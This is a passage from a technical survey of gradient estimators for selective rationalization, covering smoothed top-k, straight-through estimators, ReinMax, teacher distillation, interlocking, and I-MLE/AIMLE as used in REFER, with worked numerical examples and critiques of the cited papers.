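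### Smoothing a dynamic program

The most general of the newer operators, from January 2026, starts from the procedure for finding the best selection. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues write top-k as a dynamic program, which solves a problem by building up from smaller ones. Let $V[i,j]$ be the highest total score from choosing exactly $j$ of the first $i$ tokens. Token $i$ is either in or out, so

$$V[i,j] = \max\big(s_i + V[i-1,\,j-1],\; V[i-1,\,j]\big).$$

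The only operation without a smooth derivative is the maximum of two numbers. A smoothed maximum, such as $\tau \ln(e^{a/\tau} + e^{b/\tau})$, replaces it, and the gradient of the final value $V[n,k]$ with respect to the scores is the soft mask. This works because the gradient of the sum of the $k$ highest scores is the hard mask, so smoothing that sum produces a soft mask.

With that formula, a token's mask entry is the probability that it appears in a randomly drawn rationale, where each possible rationale of $k$ tokens has a probability proportional to $e^{\text{total score}/\tau}$. In the running example at a temperature of 0.2, "plot truly" has a probability of 0.56 and "plot dull" 0.21. The mask is 0.04, 0.87, 0.12, 0.67 and 0.30, which sums to exactly two.

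The choice of smoothing matters because the program handles the tokens in order. The logarithmic formula comes from Shannon entropy, and Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues prove that it is the only separable smoothing (one that treats the two options by the same kind of sum) that makes the operator permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling the tokens along with their scores shuffles the mask in the same way and changes nothing else. The proof works because only this smoothed maximum gives the same result for three numbers whichever two it combines first.

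The sparse alternatives lack this property. One of them uses Gini entropy, a quadratic measure of spread. With a budget of one, three tokens with equal scores should each get a third, but the Gini version gives them 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38 because the last token enters the calculation at a different stage. A word's mask value therefore depends on its position as well as its score. The Shannon version always gives every word some weight, whereas the Gini and Tsallis versions can give exact zeros (Tsallis entropy is a compromise between Shannon's and Gini's). They can also return the exact hard mask at a temperature above zero, and the gradient then vanishes, as it does in SPECTRA.

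This conflict between sparsity and equal treatment comes from smoothing each step of the recursion, not from soft selection itself. Without its bonus for neighbours, SPECTRA's quadratic problem is both sparse and equivariant, because the squared term applies to the whole mask at once.

The dynamic program takes time and memory proportional to $nk$. A parallel processor can work on all values of $j$ at once, so only about $n$ steps must run in sequence. For a review of 231 words and a budget of 46, the table has about 11,000 entries, so neither time nor memory would be an obstacle. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues tested the operator on choosing items under a weight limit, stocking a simulated shop and identifying which three digits make up a blended image, but not on rationales. In the image test, the sparse versions quickly settled on hard selections and reconstructed the images at least as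 well as LapSum and an optimal-transport operator.

The operator can also sample a hard rationale instead of returning the average. It goes through the table from the last token to the first and samples whether to keep each one, given how much of the budget is left. The result has exactly $k$ ones and no fractional entries for the predictor to exploit. However, a hard sample has no useful derivative, so training with it needs a separate rule for the backward pass.

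## Straight-through estimators: a hard mask forwards, a soft gradient backwards

A straight-through estimator uses the hard mask in the forward pass, so the predictor receives each word in full or not at all. In the backward pass, it computes gradients as if the selection had been the identity or a soft mask, either of which has a useful derivative. Bengio, Léonard and Courville proposed the method in 2013 for networks with random units. It takes no more computation than ordinary backpropagation, and its gradient has much less variance than REINFORCE's but is biased. Extractors trained this way can also fail for reasons that a better gradient would not fix.

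### One line of code

The whole estimator fits into one line:

$$m = m_{\text{soft}} + \operatorname{stopgrad}\big(m_{\text{hard}} - m_{\text{soft}}\big).$$

The stop-gradient function returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, so the two soft terms cancel and leave the hard mask. In the backward pass, the function is treated as a constant. The bracket therefore has zero gradient, and the derivative of $m$ is that of the soft mask. *Look Beyond the Question* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for top-k selection of image patches from scanned tissue slides, with a chain of softmaxes as the soft mask. A slide can have tens of thousands of patches, and the system retrieves 96 for each question.

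The identity version uses the scores in place of $m_{\text{soft}}$. The table applies both versions to "the plot is truly dull", using the soft mask with a common cut-off and a temperature of 0.2.

| Token | Score | Hard mask | Loss by mask entry | Loss by score, identity | Loss by score, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| plot | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
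| is | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
| truly | 0.7 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.37 |
| dull | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.56 |

Either way, gradient descent lowers the score of "truly" and raises the score of "dull". "Dull" gets a gradient even though the mask drops it, provided that the task model multiplies its embedding by zero. If the software deletes the word from the input instead, there is no multiplication to differentiate.

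The two versions treat the budget differently. If selecting each word in a text would lower the loss a little, the identity version raises all the scores, which may leave the selection unchanged, whereas the soft version compares each word with the others. But the soft version passes very little gradient to words far from the cut-off. A word with a score of −1 would get about 0.15 per cent of the gradient it would get from the identity version, however useful the word was.

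With a straight-through estimator, unlike an ordinary soft mask, the temperature affects only the backward pass. The developer can therefore keep it high enough for a steady gradient without passing dropped words to the predictor at reduced weight. The predictor also trains on the kind of input it will get at test time.

### Where the gradient is wrong

The estimator treats the slopes at the current mask, where "truly" is fully present and "dull" fully absent, as constant throughout the swap. In this example, it predicts a change of −0.8 when the true change is −1.0. The error is harmless here because the sign is right, but the sign isn't guaranteed to be right in other cases. A predictor trained only on hard masks never receives a partially masked word, so its training doesn't directly control the slope for mask values between 0 and 1.

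The estimate can mislead when two words matter only together. Take the review "the film is not good", and suppose the extractor keeps "the film", for a loss of 1.2. Adding "not" alone tells the predictor nothing, while "good" alone makes the review look positive and raises the loss by 0.5. With both words, the loss is 0.2. If the other words have no effect, a formula that fits these values is

$$L = 1.2 + 0.5\,m_{\text{good}} - 1.5\,m_{\text{not}}\,m_{\text{good}}.$$

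At the current mask, the derivative is +0.5 for "good" and 0 for "not". The estimator therefore predicts that selecting both words would raise the loss by 0.5, when doing so would actually lower the loss by 1.0, and training lowers the score of "good" further. If "not" were already in the rationale, the derivative for "good" would be −1.0. A system that samples its masks can escape if "not" appears in more than a third of the samples, because the average derivative for "good" is then negative. Deterministic top-k selection doesn't sample masks, so it can escape only if "not" enters the rationale for some other reason.

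### Less bias, more variance

In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) describe later findings about this bias when one option is chosen at random from several. The exact gradient of the average loss depends on the difference in loss between each pair of options. On average, the straight-through estimator with temperature 1 replaces each difference with a first-order approximation, the slope of the loss at the option drawn multiplied by the distance to the other option. The approximation is exact if the loss is linear.

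ReinMax, an estimator from 2023, uses the average of the slopes at the two ends, which is also exact for quadratic losses. Suppose the extractor always keeps "plot" and picks "truly" as the second word with probability 0.9 or "dull" with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the loss is quadratic, with a slope of −0.8 at the start of the swap from "truly" to "dull" and −1.2 at the end. The exact gradient with respect to the score of "dull" is −0.09.

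| Estimator | "Truly" drawn (90%) | "Dull" drawn (10%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-through | −0.072 | −0.108 | −0.076 | 0.011 |
| ReinMax | −0.040 | −0.540 | −0.090 | 0.150 |

The straight-through estimate is too small because nine draws in ten use the slope at the "truly" end. ReinMax gives both ends equal weight, so it multiplies the rare draw by five, which makes its estimate noisy. In this example, the straight-through estimator has the lower mean squared error unless training averages more than about a hundred draws.

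The same trade-off appeared when Wang and Bui trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few discrete codes and reconstructs the input from them. For a fixed batch of data, the standard deviation of the gradient was 2.73 with the straight-through estimator and 7.40 with ReinMax, or about seven times the variance. They traced the noise to one term of ReinMax that depends on the draw. Replacing the draw in that term with the most likely option cut the standard deviation to 2.87, but added so much bias that the estimator no longer worked in practice. Their two estimators have a little more bias than ReinMax but less variance. They report better autoencoders as a result, although each gradient takes about three times as long to compute.

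These results apply only partly to extractors. A deterministic top-k mask is not sampled, so its straight-through gradient is biased but has no sampling noise.

### A small extractor with a teacher

*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses straight-through training in a select-predict pipeline. The extractor draws a soft Gumbel-softmax value for each token and rounds it to 0 or 1. The predictor receives the rounded mask, and the backward pass treats the rounding as the identity. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training.

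A penalty controls the length:

$$L_{\text{select}} = \Big(\sum_t m_t - n\,\pi\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the target share. A rationale that is ten words too short costs as much as one that is ten words too long. The penalty acts on the rounded mask, so its gradient also depends on the straight-through rule. It pushes every token's mask value equally hard, without regard to which ones are useful.

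Dai and Goebel wanted to improve extractors built on small networks. Their method, REKD, first trains a larger system of the same design, the teacher. The small system, the student, then minimises a mixture of its own loss (30 per cent) and a distillation loss (70 per cent), which rewards it for matching the teacher's class probabilities and its soft choice for each token. If $q^S$ and $q^T$ are the student's and the teacher's soft values for keeping a token, the derivative of the matching term for the student's score is

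$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\big(q^S - q^T\big).$$

This derivative acts directly on the scores, as the loss on gold rationales does, so it doesn't have to pass through the selection.

The ablations use vision Transformers of two sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with image patches in place of tokens. The target is 15 per cent of the patches. The figures are accuracies averaged over ten runs.

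| Training | Small | Tiny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No teacher | 0.889 | 0.797 |
| Teacher of the student's own size | 0.911 | 0.820 |
| Larger teacher, predictions only | 0.702 | 0.650 |
| Larger teacher, rationales only | 0.967 | 0.930 |
| Larger teacher, both, without the student's own loss | 0.967 | 0.928 |
| Larger teacher, both (REKD) | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| Whole image, no teacher | 0.981 | 0.968 |

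Without a teacher, the smaller student network loses 17 points when it can use only 15 per cent of the image. Training it to match the teacher's patch selection recovers most of those points with the same amount of image, so the main problem was which patches it selected. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the rationale-matching loss, which needs no gradient through the selection. The student's own loss, which does need that gradient, adds 0.1 and 0.8 points. The teacher, which learned from class labels alone and reached 0.964, still needed the straight-through gradient.

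On IMDB film reviews, the target was 10 per cent of the text.

| Network | Whole text | No teacher | With teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

BERT Base does almost as well with a tenth of the text as with all of it, so biased gradients are good enough for a capable network on this task. The students do better with a tenth of the text and a teacher than with the whole text and no teacher. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the full-text students had missed. But the comparison doesn't include full-text students with a teacher. The students are also compared only with other versions of themselves, so the results don't show how the straight-through method compares with other estimators.

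The evaluation also deliberately leaves out human judgement. Dai and Goebel argue that measuring agreement with annotators penalises a model for revealing a bias it has, such as diagnosing cancer from the hospital's name in a radiology report. This is a fair objection to using plausibility as a measure of faithfulness. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a private code between extractor and predictor also raises it. Dai and Goebel expect imitating a teacher to make such codes harder to form, but the accuracy figures can't confirm this.

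### Top-k in training as well as at test time

The length penalty controls only the average length of the rationale. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) instead have their Transformer extractor keep the top 10 per cent of tokens in training and at test time, so the predictor always gets the same share of the text and there is no length penalty to tune. They pass the gradient with the straight-through method of Bengio and colleagues, which they chose because they considered it simpler than REINFORCE. The paper doesn't specify whether the identity or a soft function replaces top-k in the backward pass.

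The basic system was unreliable. On hotel reviews judged for location, annotators had marked an average of 26 per cent of the words it selected, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. Plyler and colleagues attribute the largest spreads to runs in which the extractor had "little or no skill".

To fix this, they changed the data. A first extractor selects words in each review, and two language models, one for each class, rewrite those words to flip the label, leaving the rest of the review unchanged. If a beer review's remarks on smell change from good to bad while its praise of the taste stays, the praise no longer predicts the rating for smell. As a control, they added rewritten reviews with the original label. The figures show what percentage of the selected words annotators had also marked. In the "correlated" set, the ratings for different aspects tend to rise and fall together.

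| Dataset | Original data | Rewritten, same label | Rewritten, flipped label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels, location | 26.1 ± 13.3 | 31.4 ± 10.4 | 39.8 ± 10.5 |
| Beer, smell, correlated | 45.4 ± 16.5 | 41.7 ± 23.7 | 61.8 ± 6.8 |
| Beer, palate, decorrelated | 46.4 ± 29.2 | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 67.8 ± 3.2 |
| Beer, appearance, decorrelated | 86.9 ± 7.4 | 82.0 ± 6.0 | 82.8 ± 8.6 |

Every column uses the same gradient estimator. On smell, flipped labels helped a great deal but extra text alone did not, which suggests that the gradient had been training the extractor to select words about the wrong aspect. On palate, extra text alone did almost as well as flipped labels, so adding text, with or without flipped labels, seems to have prevented the failed runs.

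### Interlocking

An extractor and a predictor can also hold each other in a bad solution. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking. In their example, a text has two sentences, the first is more informative, and the extractor must pick one. Suppose it starts by picking the second. The predictor trains on second sentences and becomes good at them. If the extractor now tries a first sentence, the predictor handles it badly and the loss goes up, so the extractor returns to the second. The losses in their example are:

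| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extractor picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1. From the combination with a loss of 2, changing only the extractor raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

Yu and colleagues prove that this structure is general. Let $\pi$ be the probability of picking sentence 1. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in $\pi$. If the predictor always adapts fully to the extractor, the loss is the lowest of these lines, and the minimum of straight lines is concave. With the two predictors in the table,

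$$L^*(\pi) = \min\big(20 - 19\pi,\; 2 + 8\pi\big).$$

This equals 2 at $\pi = 0$, rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, and falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. An extractor that starts near zero would have to pick the better sentence two-thirds of the time before picking it more often reduced this value. At $\pi = 0$ the exact slope is +8, so gradient descent moves away from the better sentence. A better gradient estimator can't help here, because even the exact gradient leads the wrong way.

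Concavity makes such traps possible but not inevitable. A predictor that could handle both sentences well would have a loss of $2 - \pi$, which falls steadily as $\pi$ rises. But a predictor isn't trained on sentences the extractor never picks. In "the plot is truly dull", the helpful −0.6 for "dull" assumes that the predictor has already learned what the word implies. If it has been trained only on words like "plot" and "truly", the derivative for "dull" may be close to arbitrary. Yu and colleagues note that sparse soft masks have the same weakness, since the predictor isn't trained on a sentence whose weight is exactly zero. In their assessment, smoothed gradients such as straight-through and Gumbel-softmax still need careful tuning or reduce accuracy.

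A2R adds a second predictor, which receives the text weighted by soft attention. The attention weights are also the extractor's selection probabilities. Training updates the second predictor on every sentence with a nonzero weight, and it trains the extractor to work with both predictors and keep their outputs close. Under certain assumptions, the soft-attention loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The minimum can still give the worse of two sentences the larger weight, because the predictor does better with both sentences as input. At test time the system therefore uses only the predictor that receives hard selections.

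### Why BERT made rationales worse

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that a larger pretrained network strengthened the lock, even though such a network should know what "dull" means from the start. They compared a three-layer recurrent network with BERT inside the same systems, on beer reviews judged for aroma. With BERT, agreement with annotators (F1) fell from 44.9 to 32.0 for the basic select-predict design of Lei and colleagues, and from 53.7 to 39.5 for FR, in which extractor and predictor share an encoder.

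They also counted outright failures, where the prediction was correct but the rationale contained at most 20 per cent of the annotated words and was at least 30 per cent filler, such as punctuation, articles and pronouns. With BERT in the basic design, this happened in 47.7 per cent of test reviews. When they raised the filler threshold to 50 per cent, the rate was 12.4 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues blame the way a Transformer mixes information between words. In the final layers of BERT and two similar networks, the vectors for different words are much more alike than in earlier layers, so the extractor can hardly tell them apart. A filler word's vector may also contain the gist of the whole review. To fix this, they use BERT's first seven layers to select words, dropping some along the way, and the last five to predict. They also add a loss that compares predictions from the rationale with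 those from the full text.

| F1 at 10% of the text, all with BERT | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic design | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| A2R | 34.3 | 41.2 | 34.6 |
| Early layers select | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Early layers select, with full-text loss | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the gain comes from selecting with the early layers. All these systems have a gradient through the selection, so the gap of 25 points or more on appearance and aroma has another cause. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because Yuan and colleagues took the figures for the first two rows from another group's paper, and their own system scores 69.2 on aroma in a separate comparison at nearly the same length. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports that some of these methods become very sensitive to their settings when BERT replaces a smaller network, so part of the gap may come from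 tuning.

### When half the rationale is enough

Even with a well-behaved network, the prediction loss barely rewards an extractor for completing a rationale. Extractors are usually trained to maximise the mutual information between the rationale and the label, in practice by minimising cross-entropy. *Breaking Free from MMI* shows that this objective has diminishing returns. In its example, "the food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half reveals the sentiment, so adding the other half barely improves the objective.

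Suppose, for illustration, that each half adds 3 to the predictor's logit for "positive". The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95 with the first half and to 0.998 with both. The loss falls by 0.64 and then by only 0.05, and the gradient shrinks too. A length penalty of 0.01 per word would be enough to make the extractor leave out the second half.

The paper tests this on beer reviews by mixing annotated words with random ones from the same review and giving the mixture to a trained predictor. Once annotated words made up more than about 60 per cent of the mixture, adding more lowered the loss much more slowly. Whether this is a defect depends on what the rationale is for. Half of the rationale is sufficient for the prediction, but removing that half wouldn't change the prediction much, so comprehensiveness suffers.

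The proposed alternative, N2R, trains the extractor to maximise the length (norm) of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the rationale. The idea is that an encoder responds strongly to features it has learned to use and weakly to the rest. This norm kept growing as the share of annotated words rose. The figures are F1 scores from recurrent networks, averaged over five runs.

| Extractor's objective | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Hotels, service | Hotels, cleanliness |
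| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction loss | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| Norm | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| Both | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Using both objectives adds 3 to 9 points without changing how gradients pass through the mask. The gain on aroma is uncertain because the prediction-loss runs there had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The norm would probably not undo interlocking, because it rewards words the encoder has learned to use, and the encoder learns from the words the extractor has been selecting.

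## REFER: estimating the gradient of the hard top-k itself

A perturbation estimator keeps the hard selection in the backward pass, where a straight-through estimator would replace it with a smooth function. It runs top-k a second time on altered scores and uses the difference between the two masks as the gradient. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) adds such an estimator to UNIREX's objective, so that the faithfulness losses train the extractor as well as the task model. Its faithfulness score was much higher than UNIREX's on e-SNLI but slightly lower on CoS-E, and the paper doesn't test the new gradient alone.

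### Two masks and their difference

The estimator is called I-MLE, for implicit maximum likelihood estimation, and comes from *Implicit MLE* (2021) by Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi. Top-k first produces the mask $m(s)$, and the predictor runs on it as usual. Backpropagation then gives $g$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each mask entry. The estimator subtracts $\lambda g$ from the scores, where $\lambda$ is a step size, and runs top-k again:

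$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\,m(s) - m(s - \lambda g)\,\Big].$$

For "the plot is truly dull" with a step size of 1, the result is:

| Token | Score | Mask | Loss by mask entry | Shifted score | Second mask | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| is | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
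| truly | 0.7 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| dull | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 1 | −1 |

Gradient descent lowers the score of "truly" and raises that of "dull", as it should. The entries add up to zero because both masks keep two words. I-MLE also needs less computation than an ordinary finite difference, which requires an extra run of the task model for every score. I-MLE shifts all the scores at once and repeats only the top-k step.

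To see why a difference between masks can approximate a gradient, take a smooth mask $\mu(s)$ with Jacobian $J$. For a small step, $\mu(s - \lambda g)$ is about $\mu(s) - \lambda J g$, so the difference divided by $\lambda$ is about $Jg$. The chain rule gives $J^{\top} g$, which equals $Jg$ if the Jacobian is symmetric, meaning that raising the score of "plot" changes the mask entry of "dull" as much as the reverse. The Jacobian is symmetric for the Shannon version of Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues' soft mask, whose entries are each word's probability of appearing in a randomly drawn rationale of $k$ words. Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022) derive I-MLE this way in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, then replace the smooth mask with the hard mask of noisy scores.

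The name I-MLE comes from a second reading of the formula. For the same distribution, the gradient of the negative log-probability of a target rationale $m'$ is $\mu(s) - m'$, and descending it makes $m'$ more likely. I-MLE therefore trains the extractor roughly as if an annotator had marked "plot" and "dull", except that the target comes from the predictor's derivatives and can only be as good as they are.

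### Why the shift needs a minus sign

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini write the shift as $s + \lambda g$, with a plus sign. Both earlier papers correctly subtract $\lambda g$. In the example, the plus sign gives shifted scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and −0.1. The top two words are still "plot" and "truly", so the gradient is zero.

The plus sign can also make a correct rationale wrong. Suppose the scores of "truly" and "dull" were swapped, so that the rationale was already right. Adding $g$ would put "truly" at 0.7 and "dull" at 0.1. The gradient would then be −1 for "truly" and +1 for "dull", and training would replace "dull" with "truly" in the rationale.

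A short proof covers the general case. The mask $m$ has the highest total under the original scores, and $m'$ has the highest total under the shifted ones:

$$s \cdot m \ge s \cdot m', \qquad (s - \lambda g)\cdot m' \ge (s - \lambda g)\cdot m.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $g \cdot m \ge g \cdot m'$, so the loss predicted from the mask derivatives falls or stays the same when $m$ changes to $m'$. A plus sign would reverse the inequality, and training would favour masks with a higher predicted loss. Minervini is an author of all three papers, so the plus sign is more likely a misprint than a mistake in the code.

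### Noise and step size

Without noise, I-MLE can still return a zero gradient. In the example, "dull" overtakes "truly" only if $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$ exceeds $0.7 - 0.2\lambda$, which requires a step size $\lambda$ above 0.25. I-MLE therefore adds random noise to the scores before selecting, which brings some words close enough to the cut-off that a small shift can change the mask. Both runs of top-k use the same noise, so any difference between the masks comes from the shift.

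Suppose, as in the first smoothing example, that we add noise only to the score of "dull", drawn uniformly from −0.3 to +0.3. The average loss then has a slope of −1.67 with respect to that score. If the mask derivatives are the same in every draw, I-MLE's estimates for "dull" behave as follows.

| Step size | Draws with a nonzero gradient | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
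| 0.01 | 1.3% | −1.33 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 13% | −1.33 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 67% | −1.33 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 83% | −0.83 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 83% | −0.08 | 0.04 |

The mean is −1.33 for any step up to about 0.6. It falls short of −1.67 because the mask derivatives underestimate the gain from the swap, as they do with a straight-through estimator. With small steps, most draws have no gradient and the rest have a very large one, so training has to average many draws. Above 0.6, the mean shrinks toward zero because the two words can swap only once per draw, however far the scores move.

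A higher learning rate would make up for the shrinkage, but large steps also distort the estimate's direction. Suppose "the" had a derivative of −0.01. At a step of 100, its shifted score is 1.1, which exceeds the 0.9 of "plot". The estimator then pushes toward replacing "plot" with "the" as strongly as toward replacing "truly" with "dull", although the first swap would reduce the loss by almost nothing. With a very large step, the second mask contains the words with the lowest derivatives, regardless of the extractor's scores.

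The usual choice is Gumbel noise, which produces exactly the distribution in the derivation when the budget is one word. With larger budgets the match is only approximate, so Niepert and colleagues also offer Sum-of-Gamma noise, designed so that the noise on $k$ selected items sums to a single Gumbel draw. REFER uses Gumbel noise.

### AIMLE: adjusting the step during training

The best step depends on how large the scores and derivatives are, and both change as training goes on. Minervini and colleagues therefore built an adaptive version, AIMLE, which sets

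$$\lambda = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert s \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The shift $\lambda g$ is then always $\alpha$ times as long as the score vector. In the example, the score vector has length 1.28 and the derivative vector has length 0.63, so without noise the words swap only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.12.

AIMLE counts the nonzero gradient entries per text and keeps a moving average. If the average is at or below a target, normally 1, it adds 0.001 to $\alpha$; otherwise it subtracts 0.001. Exchanging one word for another changes two entries, so a target of 1 means one exchange for every two texts. Most words in most texts still get no gradient in a given step, but over many steps all the words that come near the cut-off receive one.

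Since $\alpha$ starts at zero, the extractor gets no gradient at first. At 0.001 per step, $\alpha$ takes more than 120 training steps to pass 0.12. Minervini and colleagues name this warm-up period as a limitation.

They also tried a two-sided difference, which is usually more accurate than a one-sided one:

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big[\,m(s + \lambda g) - m(s - \lambda g)\,\Big].$$

Here a plus sign does belong in the first term, which may be how one got into REFER's formula.

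Minervini and colleagues tested the estimates on the random choice of one option out of 10 to 50, a problem small enough to compute the exact gradient. AIMLE's estimates were closer in direction to the exact gradient than those of I-MLE, the straight-through estimator and REINFORCE, and needed far fewer samples. With the best of the many step sizes they tried, I-MLE did about as well as AIMLE, so AIMLE's advantage over I-MLE is mainly that it doesn't require a search for the step size.

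### UNIREX's losses with a path to the extractor

REFER has a separate task model and extractor, like UNIREX's Dual LM version, and trains them with UNIREX's task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and plausibility losses, including the margins. Unlike that version, REFER uses AIMLE to pass the gradients of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses back through the mask to the extractor.

If the extractor picks "plot" and "truly", REFER can therefore train it to pick "dull", as well as training the classifier to use the words it receives. The extractor can learn this way even without gold rationales, whereas UNIREX then falls back on an attribution algorithm. The classifier still adapts to the extractor, so a good score could still reflect that adaptation rather than a better rationale.

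### Results on e-SNLI and CoS-E

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compare systems with the composite score from the UNIREX paper, which averages faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. Before averaging, they convert each raw score $x$ to its normalised relative gain:

$$\text{NRG}(x) = \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}},$$

where the best and worst values come from the methods in the comparison. The faithfulness score is the average for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the plausibility score averages two measures of agreement with gold rationales.

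The results on e-SNLI, with the raw faithfulness measures first, are:

| System and explanation losses | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Faithfulness NRG | Plausibility NRG | Composite NRG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNIREX, separate models, plausibility only | 0.311 | 0.371 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| UNIREX, separate models, both | 0.335 | 0.346 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
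| UNIREX, shared encoder, both | 0.353 | 0.356 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| REFER, plausibility only | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| REFER, faithfulness only | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| REFER, both | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

REFER's lead over UNIREX in faithfulness, 0.88 against 0.57, comes entirely from sufficiency. The classifier is almost as confident on REFER's rationales alone as on the full text. REFER's comprehensiveness is a little lower than UNIREX's, meaning that removing its rationales lowers the classifier's confidence slightly less. REFER also classifies slightly better, with an F1 score of 91.1 compared with 90.6 for UNIREX's shared encoder.

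On CoS-E the picture is different:

| System and explanation losses | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Faithfulness NRG | Plausibility NRG | Composite NRG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNIREX, separate models, both | 0.293 | 0.321 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.813 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder, both | 0.390 | 0.424 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.805 |
| REFER, plausibility only | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.805 |
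| REFER, faithfulness only | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.762 |
| REFER, both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.808 |

REFER's abstract claims a 3 per cent gain in the composite score on CoS-E, but in the paper's results REFER scores slightly lower than UNIREX's separate models. Adding the faithfulness losses to REFER improved sufficiency and worsened comprehensiveness, so the faithfulness score hardly changed. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also varied the loss weights on CoS-E and found that plausibility tended to fall a little as faithfulness rose.

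On both datasets, REFER does much better than UNIREX on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness. One possible reason is the redundancy that *Breaking Free from MMI* describes. If two words each reveal the answer, the derivative for each is small until the other is removed, so the estimator gives the extractor little gradient signal to include both words in the rationale.

### Was it the gradient?

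REFER and UNIREX both use BigBird-Base, so the base model does not explain REFER's lead on e-SNLI, but other differences might. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini copied UNIREX's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the system. They chose REFER's loss weights and the share of tokens to select by grid search, while UNIREX averaged its faithfulness losses over five fixed shares. They do not report how much scores varied between training runs, although UNIREX's varied a lot on some datasets.

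Without a faithfulness loss, REFER is trained only with a task loss on the full text and a plausibility loss on the scores. Neither depends on the mask, so AIMLE has no gradient to pass back, and REFER should behave like UNIREX's separate models. Yet its sufficiency on e-SNLI was 0.177, compared with 0.371 for UNIREX (lower is better). Even without a faithfulness loss, REFER scored better on faithfulness than every version of UNIREX.

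The task loss may explain this. REFER's equations apply it to the full text, but the paper's introduction describes a model that predicts from the selected words. A classifier trained on selected words would have better sufficiency and probably lower accuracy, and this version of REFER had a lower F1 score than UNIREX (87.8 against 90.8). If REFER was trained that way, AIMLE would have carried a gradient after all, but REFER's objective would no longer be UNIREX's with one addition.

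The closest thing to a test of the gradient is to compare how much each system gains from the faithfulness losses. On e-SNLI, the losses improved sufficiency by 0.137 in REFER and by 0.025 in UNIREX's separate models. This is what we would expect if training the extractor as well helps, but each version was tuned separately, and on CoS-E the losses raised UNIREX's comprehensiveness and lowered REFER's.

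An ablation could settle the matter by training REFER twice with the same code, budget and weights, but with a stop-gradient after the mask in one of the runs. The paper doesn't include this ablation, which would take a one-line change.

The composite score makes the gap harder to interpret because it depends on which methods are in the table. The select-predict system A2R has the worst comprehensiveness on e-SNLI, 0.053, which stretches the scale so far that the differences between REFER and UNIREX almost vanish. If the table held only the six versions of UNIREX and REFER above, comprehensiveness would run from 0.305 to 0.353. With the same raw scores, UNIREX with a shared encoder would then overtake REFER with both losses on the faithfulness score, 0.52 to 0.49.

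### One word may be too few

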